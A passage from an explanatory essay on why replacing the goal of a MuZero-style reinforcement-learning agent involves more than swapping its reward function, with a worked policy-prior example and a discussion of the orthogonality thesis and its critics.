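Even exact transition probabilities wouldn't prepare the agent for every change. Suppose a lamp and a buzzer always switch on together. An agent can plan for either without knowing whether the lamp triggers the buzzer. If someone cuts the wire between them, the agent may not be able to predict what will happen from the transition probabilities it has learned. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to changed environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

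**Changing a MuZero-style agent's goal means replacing more than the reward function.** Much of what the agent has learned depends on its old reward. In an idealised agent with a separate model, planner and reward function, one could swap the reward function and leave the rest alone.

| Part of the agent | What happens when the reward changes |
|---|---|
| Encoder and dynamics function | Still useful where they retain what the new reward depends on |
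| Reward predictions | Need new training with examples of the new reward |
| Value predictions | Still estimate returns under the old reward |
| Policy prior | Still directs the search towards the old actions |
| Recorded play | Covers mainly the situations to which the old goal led |

Swapping in a new reward can fail because of the policy prior alone. Suppose the corridor agent's model includes the lamp, and the new reward is for waiting in A while the lamp is green. An engineer replaces the reward predictions with correct ones and resets all value predictions to zero, but keeps the old prior, which gives moving right a probability of 0.99 and waiting 0.01.

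If neither action has shown any return yet, MuZero's search rule compares only the exploration terms. After $N$ visits to moving right and none to waiting, the search keeps choosing to move right as long as

$$\frac{0.99}{1+N}>0.01$$

This holds until $N$ reaches 98. MuZero runs only 50 simulations per search in Atari, so the search would never try waiting, even though the model would have predicted the reward correctly. Adding noise to the prior or retraining it would fix this, but the agent would then be learning a new policy, not just receiving a new goal.

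Exploration habits are harder to replace, because they have already determined the experience the model was trained on. A new goal may require the actions for which MuZero's model is least accurate, and a new reward can't supply the missing experience. Sekar and colleagues found this when they tried to teach a simulated cheetah to flip using data from its running.

Previously learned behavior sometimes helps with a new task, as it did for Walker and colleagues' agent in Crafter. But that agent had explored without a task reward, and behavior learned for one narrow reward may help less with another.

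### What this means for the orthogonality thesis

These limits are evidence against easily exchanging goals in current agents, but they don't refute the orthogonality thesis. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* explains that the thesis requires only that some possible agent combines a given goal with high intelligence, not that every design works with every goal. The thesis is not a prediction about the agents people will build, and *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticises expecting intelligence and motivation to be almost unrelated in practice just because such combinations are possible.

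*The Obliqueness Thesis* disputes the stronger version of the thesis, which allows no extra difficulty in building an agent for a particular goal beyond the difficulty of the goal itself. On the essay's reading, this implies that the program for an agent should be about as complex as its intelligence and its goal added together:

$$C(\text{agent})\approx C(\text{intelligence})+C(\text{goal})$$

The essay argues that agents don't generally divide neatly into beliefs and values, since animals that can't do mathematics, for example, won't value mathematical beauty as mathematicians do. A reader replied that the weaker thesis still holds, because a sufficiently intelligent agent with an accurate picture of the world could in principle have any coherent goal.

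A comment on *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals* goes further and rejects the thesis outright, because some goals don't fit into a simple world model. That limit applies to agents that know too little, such as one whose latent states omit the corridor's lamp, but a richer model removes it. The objection doesn't show that greater intelligence would favour one goal over another.

Much of the disagreement about exchangeability depends on whether one measures the added complexity of the program or the computation needed to retrain the agent. A new reward function for the lamp might take one line of code, and an agent with a good model could derive the new values and policy from it. The program would hardly become more complex, but the agent might need millions of imagined steps to retrain.
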